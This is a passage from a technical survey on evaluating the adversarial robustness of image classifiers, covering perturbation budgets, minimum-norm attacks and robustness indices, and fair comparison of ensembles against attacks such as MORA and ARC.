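|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | 80.91 / 46.37 | 72.03 / 33.13 | 67.61 / 21.98 | 35.28 / 10.88 |
| One step, random start | 84.12 / 42.88 | 79.49 / 0.00 | 73.67 / 0.00 | 33.31 / 0.00 |
| One step, larger random start and perturbed weights | 80.76 / 44.97 | 71.91 / 30.60 | 63.73 / 19.55 | 29.19 / 8.85 |

The clean accuracy changes with the budget, so the results must come from different trained networks, since each network has only one clean accuracy. Lin also tunes the third method's settings separately for each budget.

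In the second row, accuracy falls from 43% at 8/255 to zero by 12/255 because training failed at the larger budgets, not because a single model lost its accuracy as the perturbations grew. One-step training can suddenly produce a network that resists one-step attacks but has no robustness to stronger ones, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

The last column deserves little weight. A classifier that assigns every CIFAR-10 image to the same class has 10% robust accuracy at any perturbation size. The best network in that column scores 10.88%, and the third method scores below 10%. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, consider robustness at 32/255 to have no practical relevance, because perturbations that large often change an image's true label.

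They also tested individual networks at several perturbation sizes, so each row below shows part of one network's accuracy curve. The networks are again ResNet-18s, and the attack is 100-step PGD, whose results at 8/255 are within about half a percentage point of AutoAttack's.

| Method | Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12% | 49.03% | 30.84% | 15.77% |
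| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.66% | 36.95% | 26.73% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.63% | 33.32% | 19.27% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.64% | 20.24% | 10.10% |

The two PGD curves cross between 8/255 and 12/255. A table that used a different model for each budget would list 49.03% and 26.73%. A reader who assumed both figures came from the same model would overestimate the first network's accuracy at 16/255 by 11 points.

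Training at a larger budget doesn't guarantee robustness at that budget. The TRADES network trained at 16/255 performs worse than its counterpart at every budget, including 16/255. A comparison across budgets therefore needs to state both the training and test budgets.

### Measuring the whole curve

An evaluator has to rerun AutoAttack at every budget to draw a curve, but a single run of a minimum-norm attack, such as AutoAttack's FAB, estimates the whole curve. In their July 2026 paper, Scionis and colleagues used seven minimum-norm attacks: PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero and APGDmin. APGDmin, their adaptation of Auto-PGD, shrinks an image's budget after a successful attack and expands it after a failed one. The seven attacks covered L1, L2, L∞ and L0, which counts the changed values.

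Each attack ran for 500 steps, or 1,000 queries (forward or backward passes through the network). The attacks were repeated against each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, for the five attacks that allow it, from five random starting points. The smallest change found for each image across all runs gives the attack frontier, the lowest curve this pool of attacks can produce.

Running the whole pool is too slow for routine use, so Scionis and colleagues looked for cheaper combinations. They measured an attack by the area under the curve it produces:

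AUREC = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from 0 to the budget where the frontier reaches zero

A stronger attack gives a smaller area. The Attack Optimality Index compares attack a with the frontier a*:

AOI(a) = ( ρ(0)·ε_min − AUREC_a ) / ( ρ(0)·ε_min − AUREC_a* )

Here ρ(0) is the clean accuracy and ε_min is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The numerator is the area between a horizontal line at ρ(0) and the model's accuracy curve under the attack. The denominator is the same area for the full pool of attacks, so an index of 1 means that the attack matches the frontier everywhere.

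Their program starts with an empty combination of attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average index most per query. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They used 30 models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 test images for each. They chose the combinations using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13.

At the usual perturbation sizes, the 12,000-query combination is a better test than AutoAttack for L2 but not for L∞. On the 13 test models, the accuracies it measures average 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's under L2 and 0.6 lower under L1, but 0.2 higher under L∞. At an L2 perturbation size of 3.0, one ImageNet model kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination.

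On the complete L∞ curves, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack for 10 of the 13 models. This comparison slightly favours the combination, because Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at only ten perturbation sizes per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues compare each one with an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real model for that image. They call its curve the defence frontier. With dᵢ(f) for the smallest change found against model f on image i:

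dᵢ* = max over all models f of dᵢ(f)

DOI(f) = AUREC(f) / AUREC*

AUREC* is the area under the defence frontier, and every area runs to the budget where that frontier reaches zero.

The index has a simpler reading. An image with smallest change dᵢ adds 1/N to the curve's height from budget 0 to dᵢ, so it adds dᵢ/N to the area. The area is therefore the mean smallest change, and

DOI(f) = Σᵢ dᵢ(f) / Σᵢ dᵢ*

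In the ten-image example, the mean is 9.0 steps for model A and 10.3 for model B. Taking the larger value for each image gives a mean of 12.0. The index is 75% for A and 86% for B, although A leads by 30 points at 8/255.

Rankings of the 30 models changed substantially with the perturbation budget. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places across the range tested. Under L∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two. Some of these changes are not meaningful, because three of the ImageNet models have accuracies within one percentage point of each other at 4/255, and the margin of error with 1,000 images is about three points.

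Scionis and colleagues show few cases where two models' accuracy curves cross beyond the usual perturbation budget. They plot one such pair for L2 and describe another, on ImageNet, as the only L∞ case they observed. There are probably more, judging by their index values. At L∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* model scores 67.8% under AutoAttack, and the largest network from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* scores 66.5%. The first model also has the higher clean accuracy on RobustBench, 92.16% against 88.74%. But the second model has the higher index, 87.7% against 83.8%, so its curve must be higher over some range, almost certainly beyond 8/255.

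Two ImageNet models with almost the same accuracy at the customary budget can have quite different indices. Under the 12,000-query combination, the model of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues scores 54.1% at L∞ 4/255 and one from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* scores 54.0%, a difference of one image. Their indices are 75.0% and 83.9%, respectively.

### How far to trust the index

All models share the denominator, so adding a model to the pool can change every score but not the order of the existing models. If a third model in the ten-image example raised the mean of the best distances from 12.0 to 15.0 steps, A would fall from 75% to 60% and B from 86% to 69%. A DOI quoted without its pool is therefore hard to interpret, and comparing a CIFAR-10 index with an ImageNet one is meaningless. Scionis and colleagues have released their pool so others can use the same reference.

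Changing the attacks is more serious because it can reorder the models. On CIFAR-10 under L0, going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries lowered the index of one model trained against L0 attacks from 60.3% to 56.8%, while the index of an L1-trained model rose from 59.8% to 63.4% and overtook it. More queries cannot make a model look more robust in absolute terms, so the L1 model's index rose only because the frontier shrank faster than the model's own distances. But the order stayed the same at all three query levels in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset.

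That stability is reassuring only for models whose gradients are useful to an attack. The pool contains no gradient-free attacks, and Scionis and colleagues accept that it doesn't faithfully test defences that mask gradients. The pool would overestimate distances for such a defence, which would raise the defence's own index and, through the frontier, could lower other models' indices.

The same limit applies to their suggested shortcut. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is below an established model's curve after 12,000, further queries from the same combinations cannot put the new model ahead, but a different attack could still lower the established model's curve.

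*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) raises another objection, that the area depends on clean accuracy and so does not fairly compare models whose clean accuracies differ. This is true, but robust accuracy at a fixed budget also counts clean errors as failures, and a user who wants correct answers would probably want both measures to count them. The area is a poor measure of how quickly accuracy falls from its starting point.

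A bigger drawback is that the integral continues until the last image fails on the most robust model, which may be well past the point where people would change the label. An image that fails at 40/255 adds five times as much to the index as one that fails at 8/255. An evaluator could stop the integral at a budget where people would still give the images the same labels, but would then have to choose and justify that budget.

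*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) also averages over budgets, but it replaces the count of correct answers with a measure of confidence. Its adversarial hypervolume uses the gap between the probability of the correct class and that of the next most likely class, or zero if the model is wrong. This can separate models with nearly equal robust accuracy. But a developer can widen the gap on correctly classified images by multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1, without changing any predicted label, so a higher hypervolume need not mean that the model classifies more images correctly.

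### Small mismatches in the budget

Seven CIFAR-10 leaderboard entries now carry the note about using 0.031 in place of 8/255, which is about a tenth of a brightness step (1/255) larger. Near 8/255, the PGD-trained network of Addepalli and colleagues loses about four percentage points of accuracy per step, so the smaller perturbation would raise its score by about 0.4 points. Neighbouring entries often differ by less than that. One entry with the note scores 59.64%, and the next, without it, scores 59.53%. Another with the note scores 53.57%, just ahead of two entries at 53.51% and 53.42%. If the scores with the note come from attacks at 0.031, measuring every entry at 8/255 would probably move these two entries below the ones they now lead.

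Normalisation can cause a much larger error. Many networks take each pixel value x as (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the training images. If σ is 0.25, changing the normalised value by 8/255 changes the pixel by only 2/255, so an evaluator who applies the perturbation limit after normalising tests at a quarter of the stated size. If accuracy fell linearly from its clean value to its value at 8/255, the same PGD-trained network would appear to have a robust accuracy of about 73% instead of the correct 49%.

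The evaluator can avoid this by making normalisation the first step of the model, so that the attack works on pixel values between 0 and 1. To check the units, the evaluator can convert the attacked images back to the 0-to-255 scale and find the largest pixel difference from the originals. With a budget of 8/255, this difference should never exceed 8, and if it never exceeds 2, the budget is in the wrong units.

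### Models tested in another norm

CIFAR-10 models, like the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, can be strong in one norm and weak in another. The table gives the training norms of five CIFAR-10 models studied by Scionis and colleagues. For each test, it shows the lower of the AutoAttack and 12,000-query results.

| Model | Trained against | L1 12 | L2 0.5 | L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade, first model | L∞ | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
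| Rade, second model | L2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| Jiang | L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Maini | L1, L2 and L∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| Zhong, PGD version | L0 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The first two rows make the fairest comparison, since both networks are ResNet-18s from the same paper. The L∞-trained network is 13 points more accurate under L∞ attacks and 39 points less accurate under L1 attacks. A leaderboard that covered only L∞ would rank it first of the five, although it has almost no robustness to L1 attacks.

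The L2-trained model has a better all-round result here than the model trained against three norms. Its lowest score in any column is 43.1%, compared with 35.5% for the other model. The two differ in more than their training norms, so this is weak evidence against training on several norms.

A model with a small lead in the norm used for training can have a much larger lead in other norms. Addepalli and colleagues compared their training method with an established one, AWP, using both to train a WideResNet-34-10 against L∞ attacks. Their model was 1.9 points better at L∞ 8/255, 3.4 points better at L2 0.5 and 8.4 points better at L1 5.

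For a classifier with a single linear boundary, wᵀx + b = 0, a conversion between norms does exist. Risse and colleagues show that the distance from x to the boundary in the Lp norm is

dₚ(x) = |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For a linear model with weights w, the L2 accuracy curve is the L∞ curve stretched along the budget axis by the factor ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This factor depends on the weights, and is 1 for weights (1, 0) but 1.41 for weights (1, 1), so the curves of two linear models can cross in one norm and not in the other. The conversion doesn't work for deep networks, because the shape of their curves can also change with the norm.

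Evaluators can combine norms by counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under the attacks in every norm, which is a much harder test. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that when the benchmark MultiRobustBench tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths, worst-case performance was below random guessing. The strongest settings may account for much of this, so such results should be reported with the perturbation budgets used.

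### What one budget implies about another

For one model, one norm and the same test images, some conclusions do carry over:

- **From a larger budget to a smaller one.** True robust accuracy at 8/255 is a lower limit for true robust accuracy at 4/255. Accuracy under attack at 8/255 is not, because the attack may have missed errors. If an attack leaves 50% at 8/255 and the true figure is 40%, a better attack at 4/255 could leave 45%. A certified accuracy does provide a lower limit, so the CROWN-IBP network's 32.24% at 8/255 also holds at 4/255.
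- **From a smaller budget to a larger one.** Accuracy under attack at 4/255 is an upper limit for true robust accuracy at 8/255, since every successful change at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one. If a paper reports a higher accuracy at the larger budget, the attack there failed, and the evaluator should add the successful images from the smaller budget.
- **Between two measured budgets.** The true curve cannot rise, but it may drop suddenly, so a straight line between two points is only a guess. The score at the smaller budget is still a safe upper limit.

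Results at different budgets support a firm conclusion in only one case: if model A's certified accuracy at 8/255 is higher than model B's accuracy under attack at 4/255, A is more robust at both budgets and every budget between them. If both accuracies come from attacks, a higher accuracy for A is good evidence when the gap is wide and the attack on A was strong, but it isn't proof. If the model tested at the larger budget has the lower accuracy, as in the 60% and 50% figures at the start, it is unclear which model is more robust until someone tests both at the same budget.

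## Evaluating ensembles of separate models

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one prediction, and comparing it fairly with another classifier takes more than testing both at the same budget. Researchers build robust ensembles hoping that a change that fools one member won't fool the others. It often doesn't when the attacker targets one member at a time. But a white-box attacker knows every member and the rule that combines them, and can search for a change that fools enough members at once. Ensembles of weakly defended models have lost most of their reported robustness to such searches. Ensembles of adversarially trained models have done better, with reported gains of about two to five percentage points over a single member.

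### Combining the outputs

Four rules are common:

- **Summed logits.** Add up each class's logits across the models and return the class with the largest total.
- **Averaged probabilities.** Convert each model's logits to probabilities, average them and return the most probable class.
- **Majority vote.** Each model votes for its top class. Ties need a rule, and Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, break them at random.
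- **Random choice.** For each image, draw one model, with probability αᵢ for model i, and return its label. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the draw.

The rules can disagree about the same image. Suppose three models look at an altered picture of a cat:

| | Logit for cat | Logit for dog | Probability of cat | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.82 | cat |
| Model 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.82 | cat |
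| Model 3 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.01 | dog |
| Combined | 5.0 | 7.0 | 0.55 | cat, 2 to 1 |

Summing the logits gives "dog", while averaging the probabilities or taking a vote gives "cat". Picking one model at random, with equal chances, gives "cat" two times out of three. Logits have no upper limit, so one badly fooled model can outweigh any number of correct ones. A probability cannot exceed 1, which limits each model's influence, although one confident model can still outweigh two less confident ones. A vote counts each model's prediction equally, regardless of its confidence.

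An ensemble that sums logits or averages probabilities normally has gradients, so the evaluator can treat it as one large network and run AutoAttack on it. A vote has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the image usually leaves every member's vote unchanged. The evaluator then has to use a smooth substitute for the vote or attack the members directly.

With random choice, the label can vary from run to run, so robust accuracy becomes the expected share of correct answers under the worst change. If fᵢ(x) is the label that model i returns, this is

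(1/N) · Σⱼ min over allowed δ of Σᵢ αᵢ · 1[ fᵢ(xⱼ + δ) = yⱼ ]

With only a few models, the evaluator can run them all and compute the inner sum exactly, without averaging over random draws.

### What the members' scores imply

Suppose three models each have a robust accuracy of 60%. Out of 100 images, each model has 40 on which some allowed change fools it, which makes 120 failures in total. A majority vote fails only when a single change fools at least two models, so each failure of the vote accounts for at least two of the 120. The vote can therefore fail on at most 60 images, and its robust accuracy is at least 40%. It can be as low as 40% if a single change fools both models 1 and 2 on each of 20 images, models 1 and 3 on another 20, and models 2 and 3 on another 20.

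At the other extreme, all three models could be vulnerable on the same 40 images, but each to different changes. If no change fools two of them at once, the vote is right on all 100 images. With the same member scores, the ensemble's accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Images that are hard for one model are usually hard for the others too, so the figure obtained by treating the failures as independent, 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%, is not a reliable estimate.

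Adding models to an ensemble lowers the minimum possible robust accuracy of its vote. If each of n models fails on a share r of the images, and n is odd, the vote can fail on a share of up to 2nr/(n + 1), or on every image if that value exceeds 1. With five models that each have 60% robust accuracy, the vote's robust accuracy could be as low as 33%, and with very many such models it could approach 20%.

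The same three models give different ranges under the other rules:

| Rule | Lowest possible robust accuracy | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Summed logits | 0% | 100% |
| Averaged probabilities | 0% | 100% |
| Majority vote | 40% | 100% |
| Random choice, equal chances | 60% | 86.7% |

If three models each fail on 40 of 100 images, their 120 failures can cover all 100 images. The accuracy of an ensemble that sums or averages their outputs can then fall to 0%, because one fooled member may be enough to change the answer. For an ensemble that chooses a member at random, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) proved two limits in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*. The ensemble is never less robust than its worst member, and its failure rate is at least the smallest value of ηₖ/k, where η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … are the members' failure rates. For these three models, that lower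 bound is 40%/3, or 13.3%.

These ranges are too wide to help much in predicting a score. The evaluator has to attack the whole ensemble to find out how often one change fools several members.

### Combining weak defences

Early ensembles tried to build a strong defence from parts that were weak on their own. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three of them:

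- Feature squeezing runs one classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the outputs differ too much.
- The specialist ensemble combines a general digit classifier with 20 others, each trained on a subset of the digits. It is meant to show low confidence on adversarial examples.
- The third system, which the researchers put together themselves, rejects an image if any of three published detectors flags it.

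They took 100 random test images from each dataset they used, discarded those the model already misclassified, and looked for small changes that would fool both the classifier and the defence. They found such changes for every remaining image, and the table gives the average L2 size.

| Defence | Dataset | Without it | Strongest part alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
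| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 3.65 | – | 3.87 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The baseline for the specialists is higher than 1.38 because those attacks had to produce a chosen wrong label with very high confidence. Twenty extra networks raised the required change by only 6%. The three detectors together raised it by about 60%, to 0.18, which is still well within CIFAR-10's usual L2 budget of 0.5.

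On CIFAR-10, beating the combined squeezing defence took a smaller change than beating colour reduction alone. An attack on the combined defence must also beat colour reduction, so the attack on colour reduction alone probably missed many smaller changes.

The detectors shared many weaknesses. Of the images that He and colleagues made to evade one detector, 96% also evaded a second, and 43% evaded the third.

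Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences, three of which were ensembles:

| Ensemble | Reported accuracy | L∞ budget | Accuracy under the new attack | L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | 0.031 | 5% | 0.031 |
| Diversity training | 48% | 0.01 | 0% | 0.01 |
| Mixed precision | 13.5% | 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.031 |

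The error-correcting ensemble takes a vote among classifiers that each split the classes into two groups. Its developers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image uniformly grey, so the original attack had clearly failed. Tramèr and colleagues removed some steps that made the gradients unreliable and aimed the attack at each wrong class in turn.

Diversity training adds a term to the training loss that encourages members to make different predictions. A more thorough standard attack was enough to defeat this defence. The original evaluation ran PGD for ten short steps on CIFAR-10. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%, and a different attack on the images still classified correctly lowered it to 0%.

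The mixed-precision ensemble takes a vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. The attackers averaged the three networks' probabilities to get a usable gradient, and 100 steps of PGD were then enough to break the defence. The two accuracies in the table were measured at different perturbation budgets, but the true accuracy at 0.1 also can be no higher than 1.5%.

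### Votes among adversarially trained models

Devvrit and colleagues built ensembles from networks that were already robust. They first summed the logits of three CIFAR-10 networks trained by the same method from different random starts. This raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.08% to 56.4% for TRADES, and from 54.86% to 55.7% for MART, a related method that accounts for whether the network classifies each training image correctly.

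They then summed the logits of one TRADES network, one MART network and one trained with ordinary PGD. Accuracy fell to 51.9%, lower than for TRADES or MART alone. On the images that AutoAttack had altered to fool this ensemble, the TRADES network was still right 65.5% of the time, the MART network 66.8% and the PGD network 48.8%. The PGD network's wrong logits were evidently large enough to outweigh those of the other two. A majority vote among the same three networks scored 57.32% under the strongest attack they found.

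To attack the vote, they tried four approaches, each of which can use an existing attack for the individual steps:

- **Summed logits.** Attack the summed-logit ensemble instead, and check whether the result also fools the vote.
- **Weakest member.** At each step, find the members that are still right, pick the one that gives the correct class the lowest probability, and take a step against that one. Stop when the vote changes.
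- **Summed losses.** Add up a loss for each member and raise the total.
- **Pairs.** Do the same for two members at a time, since fooling two is enough.

The attacks gave very different scores for the same vote among the TRADES, MART and PGD networks:

| Attack | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| Summed logits, FAB | 77.05% |
| Summed logits, AutoAttack | 65.22% |
| Weakest member, PGD | 63.29% |
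| Summed logits, PGD | 63.18% |
| RayS, which sees only the final label, on about 2,500 images | 62.57% |
| Summed losses, all three members | 61.26% |
| Summed losses, pairs | 60.59% |
| Weakest member, FAB with stronger settings | 59.03% |
| Weakest member, AutoAttack | 57.32% |

The summed-logit attack is a poor substitute for attacking the vote directly. It lowers the summed-logit ensemble's accuracy to 51.9% but leaves the vote's accuracy at 65.22%, because many of the images it produces fool only the PGD network.

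Even 57.32% is probably too high. The vote fails on an image if any two members can be fooled together, so an image should count as robust only if it survives the attacks on all three pairs. Devvrit and colleagues instead measured accuracy separately for each pair and reported the lowest. They also took the lowest accuracy under any single attack, whereas AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack.

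The evaluation used only the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, with extra restarts, because the full set was slow. On a sample of 1,000 images, FAB and Square Attack found only one adversarial example that APGD had missed, so omitting them made little difference.

### Where the gain comes from

Devvrit and colleagues attribute the gain to differences in the training losses. They attacked the two networks in each pair separately and measured the cosine of the angle between the resulting changes to the input, which is 1 if the changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Under PGD, the average cosine was 0.485 for two TRADES networks, 0.365 for TRADES and MART, and 0.20 for TRADES and the PGD-trained network. Two PGD-trained networks also had a low cosine, 0.24, so part of the difference seems to come from ordinary PGD training itself.

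Voting ensembles follow the same pattern. Under the weakest-member version of AutoAttack, a vote of three TRADES networks scores 54.9%, less than a percentage point above a single TRADES network and below the 56.4% from summing their logits. Replacing one of the three with the PGD network, which scores 46.94% alone, raises the vote's score to 56.03%. A less robust network can evidently help if the perturbations that fool it differ from those that fool the others.

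They then tested all 35 three-network ensembles from a pool of seven networks. To avoid attacking every combination, they also attacked each network separately, pooled the altered images and counted how many each trio still classified correctly by majority vote. This shortcut's ranking agreed moderately with the full results, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.5, and its top three always included the best ensemble.

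That ensemble scored 59.84%, 2.2 points above its best member, TRADES-AWP, which is the most relevant baseline at 57.6%. The paper's baseline for its first ensemble, 54.86%, is the score of MART, which is not a member of this one. Without TRADES-AWP in the pool, the best voting ensemble scored 59.2% and its best member 54.65%, a gain of about 4.5 points. Picking the highest of 35 scores also slightly inflates the winning result, since the top five are within 0.7 points of each other.

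The paper's introduction gives the perturbation budget as 8/255, but the experiments used 0.03, which is smaller by about a third of a brightness step. RobustBench lists a TRADES-AWP network trained without extra data at 56.17%, 1.4 points below the paper's TRADES-AWP score, and the smaller budget would explain a gap of about that size. The ensemble's 59.84% should therefore not be compared with scores measured at 8/255.

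### A stronger attack on votes

In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) built an attack that works on ensembles that sum logits, average probabilities or vote. For voting ensembles, it divides each member's logits by 0.1 before converting them to probabilities, which gives something close to an all-or-nothing vote that still has a gradient.

Ensemble members trained for diversity often have gradients that point in different directions, so their sum can be small or misleading to an attacker. At each step, the MORA attack reweights the members by how easy they appear to attack, estimated from how the ensemble's output responds to each of them. It can fool ensembles that sum their members' logits while most of the members still classify the input correctly.

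Most of the ensemble defences that Yu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had robust accuracy at or near 0% for L∞ changes of up to 0.02. Many of these defences relied on diversity instead of adversarial training.

Yu and colleagues did not test MORA on the ensembles of Devvrit and colleagues, whose members were trained separately by different methods and may hold up better. But MORA beat the other attacks on every ensemble Yu and colleagues tested, including those that combine their members by voting, so the gain of 2.2 points needs to be checked against MORA.

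### Choosing a model at random

Choosing a model at random is attractive because only one model has to run per image. Boosted adversarial training (BAT) chooses between two models. The first gets ordinary adversarial training, and the second trains on adversarial examples made for the first. BAT chooses the first model about 90% of the time.

BAT's developers attacked it with PGD on the average of the two models' losses, weighted by the probability of drawing each model. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this attack can miss adversarial examples even when the models are linear.

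An attack that maximizes the models' average loss can overstate an ensemble's accuracy. Suppose an input has two values, the L2 budget is 1, and each of two models is equally likely to be drawn. Model 1 errs once the first value rises by more than 0.9, and model 2 errs once the second value does. Raising either value by 1 fools one model, so the expected accuracy is 50%. Raising both by 0.71 fools neither. But if each model's logit margin equals its remaining distance from an error, the two cross-entropy losses add up to 1.20 when both values rise by 0.71 and only 1.09 when one value rises by 1. An attack that finds the highest average loss would therefore raise both values, and the measured accuracy would be 100%.

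Using a random start or more restarts doesn't make such an attack stronger. For a pair of small ResNet-20 networks, accuracy under the attack was 61.10% with a fixed start, 62.80% with a random start and 62.95% with ten restarts.

The proposed alternative, ARC, takes the members one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be drawn. For each member, it uses a linear approximation to estimate the nearest point where the label changes, then moves the image in that direction. It keeps the move only if the expected accuracy does not rise. The table compares the two attacks on BAT pairs.

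| Network and dataset | Budget | Single model | BAT pair, average loss | BAT pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | L2 128/255 | 62.43% | 69.21% | 55.44% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | L∞ 4/255 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

In every row, the apparent gain becomes a loss. The second model has almost no robustness of its own, so the ensemble is rarely correct under attack in the 10% of draws that select it. In the first row, 0.9 × 45.66% is 41.1%, close to the measured 40.71%.

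Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that makes an ensemble's members vulnerable to different changes. Each network was about 87% accurate on images made to fool another, but failed completely on images made to fool itself. Under the ARC attack at 8/255, a network chosen at random from the three was right 14.88% of the time, compared with the roughly 58% expected from those figures. Attacking the networks separately had missed changes that fool several at once.

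Their 2023 paper works out when random choice can help. For two models with failure rates η₁ and η₂, let R be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either model but not both with the same change. Drawing them with equal chances gives a failure rate of

½ (η₁ + η₂ − R)

This beats the better model only if R is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. Otherwise it is best to use the better model every time, and no other drawing probability, such as BAT's 90%, can be the unique best choice. For the ResNet-20 pair, η₁ is about 54% and η₂ about 100%, so R would have to exceed 46%. The two models would then have to share no adversarial example on about 84% of the images where the first is vulnerable.

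Dbouk and Shanbhag used this result to design BARRE, a training method that keeps every member of the ensemble robust. Training starts with one adversarially trained network. Each later network begins as a copy of the previous one and trains on images perturbed to fool the whole random ensemble, including the new network. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 under the ARC attack at L∞ 8/255.

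| System | Rule | Operations per image | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | – | 1.1 billion | 80.96% | 48.72% |
| Four networks, trained independently | random choice | 1.1 billion | 80.99% | 51.43% |
| Four networks, BARRE | random choice | 1.1 billion | 83.54% | 52.13% |
| Four networks, MRBoost | summed outputs | 4.4 billion | 85.07% | 52.15% |

Independent training accounts for 2.7 of the 3.4 points of robust accuracy that BARRE gains. These gains are much smaller than the 10 to 15 points first reported for BAT on CIFAR-10 at this budget, but they are more credible because they were measured with the attack that broke BAT. The random ensembles take no more computation per image than one network, though they need four times the storage and several times the training.

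### Mixed classifiers

Some ensembles aim to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. A mixed classifier combines a robust network with an ordinary one, which is more accurate on unaltered images but easy to fool. In its simplest form, it computes

p(x) = α · p_robust(x) + (1 − α) · p_ordinary(x)

In the worst case, the attacker makes the ordinary network assign probability 1 to a wrong class. The mixture still returns the right label if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than (1 − α)/α, which is about 0.67 when α = 0.6. The robust network therefore needs high confidence when it is right under attack, but low confidence on the clean images it gets wrong, so that the ordinary network can correct those errors.

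Adaptive smoothing adds a network that adjusts the mixture for each image. MixedNUTS applies a nonlinear function to outputs before mixing them and needs no further training. The table compares their figures in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, for CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255, with those of two single networks similar in design to their robust members.

| Entry | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
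| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 68.06% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 50M generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, 50M generated images | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |

Compared with the plain WideResNet, MixedNUTS gains 1.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.0 point of robust accuracy. It makes about 29% fewer errors on unaltered images, so the trade may suit a user who expects few attacks. Adaptive smoothing gains about as much clean accuracy but loses 2.6 points of robust accuracy. The best-known figure for MixedNUTS comes from its developers' own adaptive version of AutoAttack, which found slightly more failures than the standard version.

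A better single network can improve both figures. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues beats both mixed classifiers on clean and robust accuracy.

### Making the comparison fair

An ensemble should at least be compared with its best single member, tested on the same images, at the same budget and with an attack at least as strong as the one used on the ensemble. The evaluator should attack the whole ensemble through the combination rule it actually uses. If the members vote, the attacks should include MORA and attacks on every group of members large enough to change the result. If the ensemble chooses a member at random, the attacks should include ARC.

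A sum, average or vote of four networks takes four times the computation of one, so even a real gain over the best member may not justify using the ensemble. Dbouk and Shanbhag's results allow a comparison at nearly equal computation. The ensembles below use MRBoost, and all the figures are for CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255.

| System | Operations per image | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet-20s | 324 million | 76.96% | 46.34% |
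| One MobileNetV1 | 312 million | 79.01% | 46.22% |
| Four MobileNetV1s | 1.2 billion | 80.14% | 49.36% |
| One ResNet-18 | 1.1 billion | 80.96% | 48.72% |

The four ResNet-20s together are over four points more robust than one of them, at 41.99%. But a single larger network that takes the same compute to run matches them on robust accuracy and beats them by two points on clean accuracy. In the second comparison, the ensemble leads by 0.6 points in robust accuracy, which is within sampling error for independent tests, and has slightly lower clean accuracy. Devvrit and colleagues did not compare their voting ensembles with a single network that takes three times the compute.

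An ensemble can also have the advantage of extra training data. RobustBench marks both mixed classifiers as using images from outside CIFAR-10, but not the two single networks listed beside them. Extra images would probably raise a single network's clean accuracy too, so a fair test would train it on the same images.

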